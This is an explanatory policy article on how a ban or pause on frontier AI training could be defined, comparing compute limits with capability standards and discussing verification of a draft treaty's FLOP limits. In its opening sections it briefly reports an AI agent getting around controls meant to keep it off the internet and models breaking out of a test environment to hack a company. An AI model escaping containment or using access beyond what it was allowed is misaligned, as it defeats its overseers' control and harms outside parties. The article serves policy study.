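# Compute Limits or Capability Standards: How to Define Forbidden AI Training

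## What does a ban on frontier AI training have to define?

A pause on frontier AI training is a commitment, law or treaty that forbids some training of AI models, either for a set time or until a stated condition is met. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models. Training is the process that turns a program with random settings into one that can write, reason or operate a computer. AI companies have paused parts of their own training, campaigners have asked governments to impose a pause on everyone, and members of the US Congress have drafted bills that would do so. Hardly anyone wants to forbid all training, which would include spam filters and weather models, so a pause has to define the training it forbids. One kind of definition sets a limit in advance on something that goes into training, such as the number of computing operations. Another kind specifies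 an ability that the trained model must not have, which requires somebody to judge whether a given model has it.

Three cases from 2023 to 2026 differed in what work they covered. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter was not binding. In September 2026, OpenAI paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models after one of its AI agents got around controls meant to keep it off the internet, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

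### The stages of making a model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Amodei said in a 2024 interview, covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, that this stage can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips.

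Post-training is further training of an existing model. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens behaviour that scores highly. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

Inference means running a model to get output, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. This doesn't change the model's parameters. In inference "with tool-use", the model can also search the web, run code or send requests to other computers. A model that uses tools over many steps is an agent. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluator gives the model tasks, runs inference and scores the results.

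These stages overlap. Reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored, and a capability evaluation is inference followed by scoring. The agent that got past OpenAI's controls on 20 September was working on a search task during a training run. Someone drafting a ban on "training" would have to decide whether that agent's web requests were part of the training or only happened during it.

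### What the three pauses leave open

The 2023 letter does not define "more powerful", and its wording supports both kinds of definition. The signatories described a race to "ever-larger" models, which refers to size and computing, with "emergent capabilities", which refers to what models can do. They also endorsed an earlier suggestion by OpenAI that leading developers limit the growth of the computing used for new models. If "more powerful" means trained with more computing, a lab would need to know how much GPT-4 took, and OpenAI's technical report on the model gave no figure. If it means more capable, a lab would need to predict how its next model would perform, and decide whether a model that beat GPT-4 at programming but lost to it at translation counted as more powerful. The Future of Life Institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", but nobody could have verified it without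 first choosing between these definitions. An open letter doesn't have to be as precise as a statute, but a statute that copied the phrase would have the same problem.

OpenAI's September statement is more specific about activities and vaguer about models. "Most capable" doesn't specify how far down the ranking of the company's models the order reached. "With tool-use" is also ambiguous, because it may describe only the inference or the training and evaluation too. If it describes all three, pretraining could have continued, since a model that is only predicting text uses no tools. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI later announced that it had "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October. The announcement's omission of pretraining is consistent with the order having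 covered only training with tools, but doesn't prove it.

OpenAI had defined a pause differently a month earlier. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after that, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Evaluation was therefore allowed under the August pause but forbidden, at least for some models, under the September one, so someone who heard only that "OpenAI has paused training" would have known little about what its staff could still do.

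Anthropic's delay is the most specific of the three about stage and timing. It moves the start of pretraining for one model from November to January. No incident prompted it; Amodei presented it as a way to meet a higher bar for security and alignment (roughly, getting a model to act on the values its developers intend), according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The delay does not cover post-training of the models Anthropic already has. It also leaves some doubt about when pretraining "starts", because developers often do smaller trial runs before the main one. Amodei would not call the delay a pause on AI development. In the same post, quoted by Common Dreams, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

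A pause also needs a defined end. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months. OpenAI said it would end its September pause once it had confirmed the fix and done more red-teaming (testing in which people or programs play the attacker), and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met both conditions. Anthropic gave a month for the end of its pause and said the pause would last "at least" six weeks. A six-month term ends on a known date, but someone has to judge whether a condition such as "the gap is resolved" has been met, and a developer eager to restart has an interest in deciding that it has.

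### Counting training compute

The input that most proposals rely on is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For language models of the usual kind, researchers estimate the total with a short formula:

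training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations the hardware performs per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

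Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens of text (10^13) takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow this run, but a limit of 10^24 would forbid it because it uses six times that much. Training a model with twice the parameters on half the text takes the same amount of compute, so a developer can trade model size against training text under either limit.

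The formula is approximate and omits some operations, notably those that compare the tokens of a long text with one another. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, the first factor should count only those active parameters. Deciding which operations to include in the total is harder, and a compute limit is exact only once the law has settled this. If the developer fine-tunes the example model on a further 10 billion tokens, the same formula gives 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the pretraining figure. The law must specify whether this counts toward the original run or as a new, very small one. It must also specify whether to count the operations used to generate the model's attempts in reinforcement learning, which take about two operations per parameter for every token, before any parameters are adjusted.

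### Rules, standards and their errors

Lawyers describe the choice between a number and a judgement as one between a rule and a standard. A rule is a legal norm whose content is settled before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h. The content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, is settled only when someone judges a case. A driver under that duty knows she must be reasonable, but she learns what speed was reasonable in the conditions only when a court decides her case.

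A bright line is a rule so precise that applying it takes measurement and little judgement, such as a speed limit. A ban on "pretraining new models" with no further definition would also be a rule, since it settles in advance which activity is forbidden, but it would be less precise. A developer could train an old model on several trillion more tokens and call the result an update.

A fixed limit can err in two ways. It is over-inclusive when it forbids conduct that doesn't cause the harm it is meant to prevent, such as driving at 110 km/h on an empty motorway in clear weather. It is under-inclusive when it permits conduct that does cause the harm, such as driving at 95 km/h in thick fog. An over-inclusive pause would forbid harmless training, and an under-inclusive one would permit dangerous training. A standard can in principle avoid both errors, because a judge can take conditions such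 as fog into account. In practice, the judge can misread the evidence, and drivers can wrongly predict how the judge will rule.

The proposed Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a US bill, combines a rule and a standard in one definition. It would halt construction of AI data centres, so it restricts buildings rather than training itself. According to the *Section by Section* summary of the bill, an AI data centre is a facility that developers or operators use for AI models "at scale", or one with a peak load above 20 megawatts and either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. "At scale" is a standard. The megawatt test is close to a bright line, but it doesn't depend on whether the facility is used for AI. The moratorium would therefore cover a liquid-cooled 25-megawatt centre that ran only climate simulations. It would cover a 19-megawatt centre full of AI chips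 only if someone found that the centre was used for AI models "at scale".

A pause on training could be defined by an input rule or a capability standard. An input rule sets a fixed limit on what goes into training, usually compute. For example, it might forbid any training run above 10^25 FLOP. A capability standard forbids models based on what they can do, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help, and someone has to judge which models meet that description. Several current proposals use capability standards. Common Dreams reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI surpassing human intellectual capabilities. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes "pacing" as moderating when developers produce AIs "above a specified capability level", so whoever carries it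 out has to specify the level.

A ban can limit either inputs or capabilities, and both kinds can be written as a rule or a standard. A ban on "very large training runs" is a standard, even though it limits an input. A ban on any model that scores above 80% on a named test limits capability, but it is a rule because it sets a fixed number, like a speed limit. That number is only as good as the test behind it, and someone has to choose the test, run it properly and make sure the model performs to its full ability. Those steps bring back much of the judgement that the fixed score was supposed to remove.

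### Who has to apply the definition

The developer is the first to apply the definition, before training begins. Under an input rule, it can calculate the training compute from the number of parameters and the number of tokens, both of which it chooses in advance. Under a capability standard, it has to forecast the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. A wrong forecast may lead a cautious developer to cancel a harmless run, or an optimistic one to go ahead with a dangerous run in good faith.

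If the pause provides for inspection, an inspector applies the definition next, partway through the training run. Under an input rule, she needs a count of the operations so far and some assurance that the developer is not training another part of the same model in a different building. She needs access to the machines or their records to get either. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training a model looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. Under a capability standard, she can test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The test measures the model only as it stood that day, so she still has to estimate what the remaining weeks of training will add.

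A court or a rival state may have to apply the definition afterwards. The court can order the developer to hand over records, hear experts and take months to decide. A rival government usually has no such powers, yet it has to decide whether to keep observing the pause itself on whatever evidence it can get. If it wrongly concludes that the other side has cheated, the agreement may collapse. The capability standard has a further drawback at this stage, because the model that the pause was meant to prevent already exists by the time anyone can examine it.

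The company pauses of 2026 show how little an outsider may see. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for about three weeks an observer relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still on. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on Anthropic's delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It accepts that something probably moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus is evidence that a delay took place, but it would not help a competitor work out whether a particular training run in December had broken the commitment.

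A phrase like "defined broadly" does little damage inside one company, because an engineer who is unsure can ask the person who wrote it. A rival government has nobody it would trust to explain the phrase, so it would have to rely on the text and on what it could check itself.

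## When does a precise rule work better than a general standard?

Lawmakers regularly face this choice in traffic codes, pollution permits and taxes, and legal scholars have a theory of when each form works better. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains it largely by the work each form requires. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to find out in advance where the line should go, whereas a standard leaves that for later. But a standard takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to obey it has to figure out what it requires, and a court has to do so again in each dispute.

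Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) uses water pollution as an example. A legislature can list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can forbid releases of "hazardous substances" and let courts decide which substances qualify. Somebody has to study every candidate before the legislature can publish a list. Without a list, nobody has to study a substance until someone wants to release it, but then several factories and courts may each study the same one.

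### How many cases make a rule worth writing

The cost side of this argument reduces to a short inequality. Let R be the cost of writing the rule and S the cost of writing the standard. Let e_r and e_s be the costs of applying the rule and the standard to one case, counting the effort of the people who have to obey as well as that of inspectors and courts. Let n be the number of cases. The rule then costs R + n × e_r in total, and the standard costs S + n × e_s. The rule is cheaper when

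n > (R − S) / (e_s − e_r)

The top of the fraction is the extra cost of writing the rule, and the bottom is the saving each time someone applies it. The condition assumes that the rule is cheaper to apply than the standard. If it isn't, no number of cases will recover the extra cost of writing it.

Here is an example with invented figures. A compute limit, which is a precise rule, costs $20 million to write, including research into where the danger starts and negotiations over which operations count. A ban on "dangerously capable" models, which is a general standard, costs $2 million to write. Checking one frontier run against the compute limit costs $300,000, and judging the resulting model's capabilities costs $1.5 million. The rule costs $18 million more to write but saves $1.2 million per run, so it breaks even at 15 runs. The standard is cheaper for 10 runs, at $17 million against $23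 million, while the rule is cheaper for 100, at $50 million against $152 million.

The number n counts cases over the whole life of the rule. If training methods improve so fast that lawmakers have to replace the rule's figure every two years, they incur much of R again each time, with only two years of cases to offset it.

A standard may also cost more to set up in AI than in other fields. A legislature can write "drive at a reasonable speed" cheaply because courts already exist to apply it. A capability standard needs people who can test advanced models, and a government would have to hire them or expand any testing body it already has. If that cost $25 million in the example, S would rise to $27 million, above R, and the rule would be cheaper from the first case. A compute limit also needs inspectors and measuring equipment, so a fair comparison includes the fixed costs of both.

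The cost of learning what the law requires also affects who obeys it. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when they can find out more cheaply what the rule requires. His encyclopedia entry says that when the law is expensive to understand, people with little to gain from an activity give it up, even if it might have been lawful, while those with a lot to gain go ahead and take their chances. Only people in between pay to find out what the law requires. A vague pause might therefore deter a university group from running a harmless experiment but fail to deter a company that expects its next model to dominate the market.

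### How precise to be

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated precision as a matter of degree and asked how precise a law should be. More precise laws make outcomes easier to predict, so people are better deterred from harmful acts, less afraid of harmless ones, and more likely to settle a dispute without a trial. But such laws also take more work to draft, are harder for legislators to agree on, put some cases on the wrong side of the line, and need revision when conditions change.

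Kaplow argued that rules can be as subtle as standards, because the amount of detail in a law is a separate matter from when the law gets its content. A tax code consists of rules, yet it contains far more distinctions than a jury would draw if asked what tax would be fair. A judge applying a standard may consider everything relevant, but only as far as time and money allow. If the reviewers under a capability standard have two weeks and one set of tests for each model, the standard will be crude in practice, however flexible its wording.

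Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, published in 1983, divided precision into three qualities. A law is transparent if its words have a clear meaning that its audience shares. It is accessible if people can apply it to a concrete situation without much effort. It is congruent if it produces the results that its makers wanted. His example was the American rule that commercial airline pilots stop flying at 60. He assumed that its purpose was to retire pilots once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeded the cost of replacing them, and he compared three ways to write it:

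- Nobody may fly after their sixtieth birthday. This is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may keep some in the air who shouldn't.
- Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. This looks congruent, but different people will interpret "unreasonable" differently.
- Nobody may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements match certain combinations in a set of tables. This may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones well, but it is laborious to use.

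A pause could take any of these forms. A limit of 10^25 FLOP is like the rule based on the sixtieth birthday, and a ban on training that poses "an unreasonable risk" is like the second version. The equivalent of the third would be a set of tables combining training compute with the type of data, the efficiency of the training method and the amount of reinforcement learning. To fill them in, someone would need to know how much each factor adds to the danger, which is probably harder to find out than how eyesight affects flying.

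Diver doubted that exceptions could fix a simple age limit for pilots. A regulator could let especially fit pilots over 60 keep flying, but it would have to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, a weightlifting and running test is clear but has little to do with flying, and a full medical definition would need the detailed tables that the simple rule avoids. Someone who wanted to exempt harmless science from a compute limit would have the same problem. "Legitimate scientific models" is vague, while "models trained only on protein sequences" is clear but could exempt a model that designs toxins and would not cover a large weather model.

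He also proposed a way to measure the three qualities, though he thought it costly and imperfect. Researchers would ask a sample of people to apply the law to hypothetical cases. They would measure transparency by how often people agreed with one another, congruence by how often people agreed with the rulemaker, and accessibility by how long people took. This would be more practical for a pause than for most laws because the rule's audience is small. Before adopting a definition, negotiators could send descriptions of twenty training runs to the main developers and governments. They could then learn whether American and Chinese officials sorted the runs differently before it led to a dispute.

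### Following a rule that misses its purpose

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer asked what it means to follow a rule when doing so doesn't serve the rule's purpose. One of his examples is a restaurant that bars dogs because they annoy the customers. The ban keeps out quiet dogs as well as noisy ones, and it does nothing about noisy people. A doorman who lets in every dog that seems quiet is applying the ban's purpose and treating the ban itself as only a rule of thumb. On Schauer's account, the ban works as a rule only if the doorman treats it as a reason in itself to turn the quiet dog away.

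Suppose a pause forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a company wants to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a weather model. If the inspector allows the run because she judges that the model wouldn't be dangerous, she has replaced the limit with a standard, and the next company will expect her to consider its argument too.

Schauer argued that a lawmaker can have good reason to want people to follow a rule even when they are sure it gives the wrong result, because people who may make exceptions will also make mistaken ones. This is a reason to stop even a run that everybody agrees is harmless, though doing so can seem irrational. The argument is good when the developer, who has a lot of money at stake, would be the one making the exception. It is weaker when an independent body could hear requests for waivers. Such a body would let the weather model through, but it would also have to consider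 every other developer who thought its own run was harmless, and the work per case would rise towards what a standard requires.

The same reasoning applies below the limit. If a company plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP that its own engineers consider dangerous, an inspector who treats the limit as a rule can't call it a breach. Another law could still forbid the run, since being under the compute limit doesn't necessarily authorise it.

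### Four kinds of ban

Arguments for compute limits often rely on the advantages of rules, and arguments for capability tests often rely on the advantages of standards. But a rule or a standard can restrict either inputs or capabilities, so there are four kinds of ban.

| | Rule: content settled in advance | Standard: content settled when someone judges the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricts inputs** | No training run above 10^25 FLOP | No "large-scale training" |
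| **Restricts capability** | No model that scores above 80% on a named test | No "dangerously capable" model |

In Kaplow's analysis, the main advantage of a rule is that people can easily find out, before they act, whether the law permits what they plan to do. A speed limit has this advantage because the driver has a speedometer, and a compute limit has it because the developer chooses how much computing to use. The 80% score limit mostly lacks it because a developer can't know before training what its model will score, though the limit makes it easier to decide whether a finished model is allowed. Much of the certainty that people expect from a rule therefore comes from restricting an input.

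A ban on "large-scale training" sets a vague limit on size, which is only a proxy for the danger. The developer knows how large its run will be but not how large a run is allowed. A judge has to decide what counts as large, so the ban is as hard to apply as other standards but lacks much of their accuracy. Its one real advantage over a fixed figure is that the meaning of "large" can change as technology improves, without a new vote or treaty.

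The standard "dangerously capable" comes closest to naming the harm, but it might not produce the right decisions because reviewers could interpret it differently. One might think a model dangerous if it could help an amateur hack a small business, and another only if it could disable a power grid. Diver made the same point about pilots. The standard "unreasonable risk" matches the regulator's purpose only if the people applying it understand "unreasonable" as the regulator does.

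The difference between a rule and a standard is a matter of degree. Kaplow observed that if everyone knows a court will rely on a particular government study of hazardous substances, a general ban on hazardous substances works almost like a list of them. Similarly, if reviewers always followed a published testing protocol, a ban on dangerously capable models would be close to a rule, however it was worded. A compute limit that left open which operations to count, on the other hand, would be partly a standard.

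### Counting frontier runs or all runs

Only a handful of companies train models at the frontier, and each does a few very large runs. These runs also differ in their data, methods and purposes. At first glance, this favours a standard, because a rule would be applied too rarely to justify the work of writing it, and a single threshold will misjudge many of the runs.

Kaplow argued that the more the harm varies from one act to another, the more a law gains from precision. A rule can provide that precision, so lawmakers could respond to varied training runs by writing detailed tables like those for the pilots. They have a reason to prefer a standard only if they can't fill in the tables yet, or if there will be too few cases to justify the work. Both are plausible with frontier AI.

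Whether there are few cases depends on what counts as a case. If n includes only frontier runs, it may be around ten a year. But a pause applies to every developer, and each has to know whether its own runs are allowed. Small and medium runs far outnumber frontier ones. In the earlier example, the standard was cheaper for ten frontier runs, but the rule becomes cheaper if we add 1,000 smaller runs and keep the original writing costs. If counting compute costs $2,000 for each smaller run and judging the model's capabilities costs $50,000, the rule costs $25 million in total and the standard costs $67 million.

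That result depends on the figure of $50,000, which is too high for most runs. It doesn't take an expert to see that a spam filter isn't dangerously capable. With the other figures unchanged, the two definitions cost the same if judging a smaller model costs $8,000 on average. If almost all smaller models are obviously harmless, the average will be lower and the standard will still be cheaper. If one in ten needs a $100,000 study, the average will be at least $10,000 and the rule will be cheaper. The cheaper definition therefore depends on the number of doubtful runs, not on the number of frontier runs or the total. Doubtful runs include those slightly smaller than the largest and further training of a model that is already strong.

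A compute limit also saves work on these doubtful runs only if lawmakers accept classifying them by compute alone. Fine-tuning a powerful model may use very little compute but change its abilities a great deal. If lawmakers want such cases examined anyway, someone has to judge each case as well as measure the compute.

### Irreversible harm

Many standards work through liability after the event. A driver who goes too fast in fog and injures someone pays compensation, and other drivers slow down to avoid the same liability. This fails if an AI company causes more harm than it can pay for, or if a model has been copied so widely that nobody can withdraw it. Advocates of a pause usually have harms of this kind in mind. A law to prevent such harms has to stop the training run before it starts, and a compute limit can do that.

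A standard can also stop a dangerous training run before it starts, if someone applies it early enough. A licensing board could assess whether each proposed run is likely to produce a dangerously capable model, and forbid the run until it has an answer. The developer would then know before training whether it could go ahead, as it would under a compute limit. Kaplow noted that his analysis needs changing for licences and other decisions about future conduct, because making those decisions more precise directly changes what people do, rather than only deterring them. Irreversible harm is therefore a good argument against waiting for a court case, but it doesn't by itself favour a rule over a licence. A licensing board does, however, have to forecast what an untrained model will be able to do.

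The break-even number also matters less when the potential harm is large, because how often a definition lets a dangerous run through then matters much more than what it costs to administer. The inequality counts the costs of writing and applying the law but leaves out the damage from wrong decisions, which we can include by adding an expected loss per run to each side. Suppose a dangerous run would do $100 billion of harm, and the chance that any given run is dangerous and gets through is 0.1 percentage points higher under a compute limit than under a capability review. The expected loss under the limit is then $100 million higher per run, compared with a saving of $1.2 million on administration. If the reviewers were more likely to miss a dangerous run by the same margin, the expected loss would be $100 million higher under the standard instead.

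Lawmakers who worry most about missing dangerous training runs can adjust either kind of definition. They can set a compute limit low, which forbids more harmless runs, or they can use a capability standard and require the developer to prove to a licensing board that its model will be safe.

### Rivals who don't trust each other's judgement

Two governments that agree to forbid "dangerously capable" models must also agree on who decides which models are dangerous. Each will suspect the other of judging its own models harmless, and neither may accept giving a neutral body access to its most advanced technology. A limit set in FLOP avoids much of this problem, because both sides should calculate the same total if they have the same records. Schauer's point about who gets to decide applies here too, since a rule takes the decision away from people the other side doesn't trust.

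This argument supports a compute limit much more than it supports rules in general. A fixed test score is also a rule, but the rival government has to trust whoever ran the test and believe that the developer didn't train the model to do badly on it.

Even with reliable records, the two sides could dispute which operations count. That dispute would probably be easier to resolve than one about danger, because they could agree on a counting method before either side had broken the limit. A disagreement about danger may not surface until a particular model exists.

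### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, applied similar reasoning to frontier AI regulation in general. They use "principle" for roughly what this reference calls a standard. For example, "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities by a specified protocol is a rule. They see the two as ends of a spectrum and expect the right position on it to differ between requirements and change over time.

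They advise policymakers to begin mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They would write some requirements as rules from the start, and they expect regulation to become more rule-based as knowledge improves. In the break-even condition, R is very high while nobody knows what a good rule would contain, and it falls as regulators learn from experience.

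Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better for anyone who rejects them. They weren't writing about a pause, and some of the assumptions apply to one better than others. One assumption is that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast. This is as true for a pause as for any other AI law, and it makes a good compute figure hard to choose. Another is that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. That is a reason to give developers flexibility in how they make a model safe, but it matters much less when the law forbids them to train the model at all.

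Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators are better at assessing what companies do than at writing detailed rules. A compute limit isn't very detailed, so this counts against it less than against a compulsory testing manual. They further assume that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. This is probably true, since a company about to spend heavily on a training run can afford lawyers and a capability forecast. A small laboratory may not be able to, and a government trying to decide whether a rival has cheated has a different problem, which money won't necessarily solve.

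They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want close oversight alongside the principles. A pause widens that gap, because a company that stops while its competitors continue can lose its market position. A principle would leave the decision largely to the company unless regulators could check the company's reasoning.

Their plan also takes time, because regulators have to watch how companies apply a principle before they can turn the good practices into rules. A six-month pause might end before they had learned enough. A longer pause would give them more time but fewer new frontier models to learn from, because it would stop companies from training them.

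## How would compliance with a compute limit be checked?

Schuett and colleagues would develop precise rules from experience. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the danger of AI escaping human control, has drafted a treaty that would set numerical limits from the first day. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states in halting progress towards AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The proposal still has supporters. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, named it as one of two deals that the US could try to negotiate with China. The draft sets its limits in FLOP and describes how governments would verify them.

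### The limits in the draft

The draft treats training differently according to its size:

- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval in advance and is subject to monitoring.
- Post-training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.
- Any training run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, but a developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to declare it to the treaty's governing body, which could refuse, monitor or pause it. Monitors would probably also check that the run used only training methods from before the treaty, because the treaty restricts research into better ones. That check would take judgement, since monitors couldn't tell from a count of operations whether a modified version of an old method counts as new.

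People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and could post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. Negotiators could also exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Each exemption would need a definition, which raises the difficulty Diver had with exempting fit pilots.

The ban would cover training runs well below the frontier. MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. It also estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many organisations that have never tried to compete with OpenAI.

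### Why limit compute if capability is the concern?

MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but it fears that by the time anyone can test a dangerous model, it may be impossible to contain. MIRI does not claim to know how much compute a superintelligence would need. It calls the 10^24 limit a gamble that nobody could build one with that much compute, using the methods and data available before the treaty. It aims to prevent superintelligence, which may be some way beyond today's best models. Because it can't tell how far, it sets the limit below those models as a precaution.

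Other researchers have recommended compute for practical reasons. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is quantifiable, that developers can measure it early and that outsiders can verify it. However, they wanted to use it as a first filter rather than as the test for a ban. MIRI gives similar reasons, adapted from a 2025 paper by Erben and colleagues, and adds that a developer is less likely to accidentally cross a compute limit than a capability limit. Compute also roughly tracks capability and cost.

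Early measurement is the easiest of these advantages to accept. Outside verification takes more work because an inspector has to know where the chips are and what they are doing, and both sides have to agree on which operations to count.

### From chips to FLOP

An inspector who can see the hardware can estimate training compute without knowing anything about the model:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

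Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

MIRI says that 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and 730 days is about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds. At full speed, the total is 16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 6.3 × 10^7, or about 10^24. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, they would need 730 ÷ 0.4 = 1,825 days, or five years.

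| Limit in the draft | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at 40% | 1,000 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 7 days | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 2 years | 5 years | 29 days |

The inspector can calculate the most computation a site could have done by assuming its chips ran at full speed the whole time. A site that has had 16 H100s for six months cannot have reached 10^24 FLOP. For a site with 1,000 chips, this calculation can't show whether the ban was broken, because the site could have broken it in a month or spent that month answering customers' questions.

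The inspector can also compare the hardware with the developer's declaration. Suppose a developer declares a model with 30 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens of text. The formula for training compute gives 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^12 = 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which the treaty body could approve. She finds that the run used 1,000 H100s for 30 days. At 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 10^24 operations, nearly twice the declared amount. The declaration is true only if utilisation was about 21%. A slow network between the chips could explain the gap, and so could a second, undeclared model. To find out which, she needs the logs of the run and someone who can read them.

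### Finding the chips

The calculation leaves out any chips that the inspector doesn't know about. Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition locate existing chips and track new ones as they leave the factory. Intelligence and police agencies would look for the existing chips using supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one country demands to see a suspicious site in another. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a similar system, in which owners would have to move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, and new chips would go only to those centres.

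The draft sets the size of a monitored cluster at 16 H100s, and MIRI concedes that governments probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters that small. MIRI is somewhat reassured that such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, because a run that long would be unprecedented and somebody might notice it. But the same cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP in less than three weeks, so the duty to seek approval would be much easier to evade than the ban.

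A higher limit would be easier to enforce. MIRI observes that 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24. But it chose the lower limit because it cared more about prohibiting dangerous runs than about ease of enforcement.

American export controls give some idea of how many chips can go missing. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, or 10% of the country's training capacity. Higher estimates put the share at 40%. If the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s, 1,000 of them could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. But the Chinese government had no reason to help enforce American controls. If it had signed a treaty, its own police would also be searching for hidden chips, unless the government itself was hiding them.

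Undeclared chips are a problem for a capability standard as well, because reviewers can't test a secret model. The problem is worse for MIRI's draft because its limit is low, so inspectors have to look for much smaller clusters than they would under a ban on frontier runs.

Only the last step of checking a compute limit is therefore cheap. Once governments have registered the chips and installed monitoring, checking one more declared run may take little more than a day of examining records. The register and the monitoring are expensive, and governments have to pay for them no matter how few runs take place. In the break-even condition, these costs count mostly toward R, the cost of setting up the rule.

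### Telling training from inference

A registered data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, so its owner has to be able to show that the chips are only running existing models. Software on the chips could report this, but the owner might tamper with it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a blog post that reviews the technical options, describes three stronger checks and concludes that at least one would have to work very well:

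- The owner proves that declared work takes up more than 95% of the chips' computation, which leaves too little for serious training.
- The system wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, which destroys any partly trained model stored there.
- Trusted computers repeat the declared work and compare the outputs, so that less than 0.01% of the outgoing data could be hidden messages. Chips that are training a model together have to exchange a great deal of data.

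The post's author knew of no prototype that met any of these targets, and considered it an open question whether governments could introduce such checks quickly. Even a perfect version would cover only registered chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the whole approach has this limit, so it cannot rule out training in a secret data centre.

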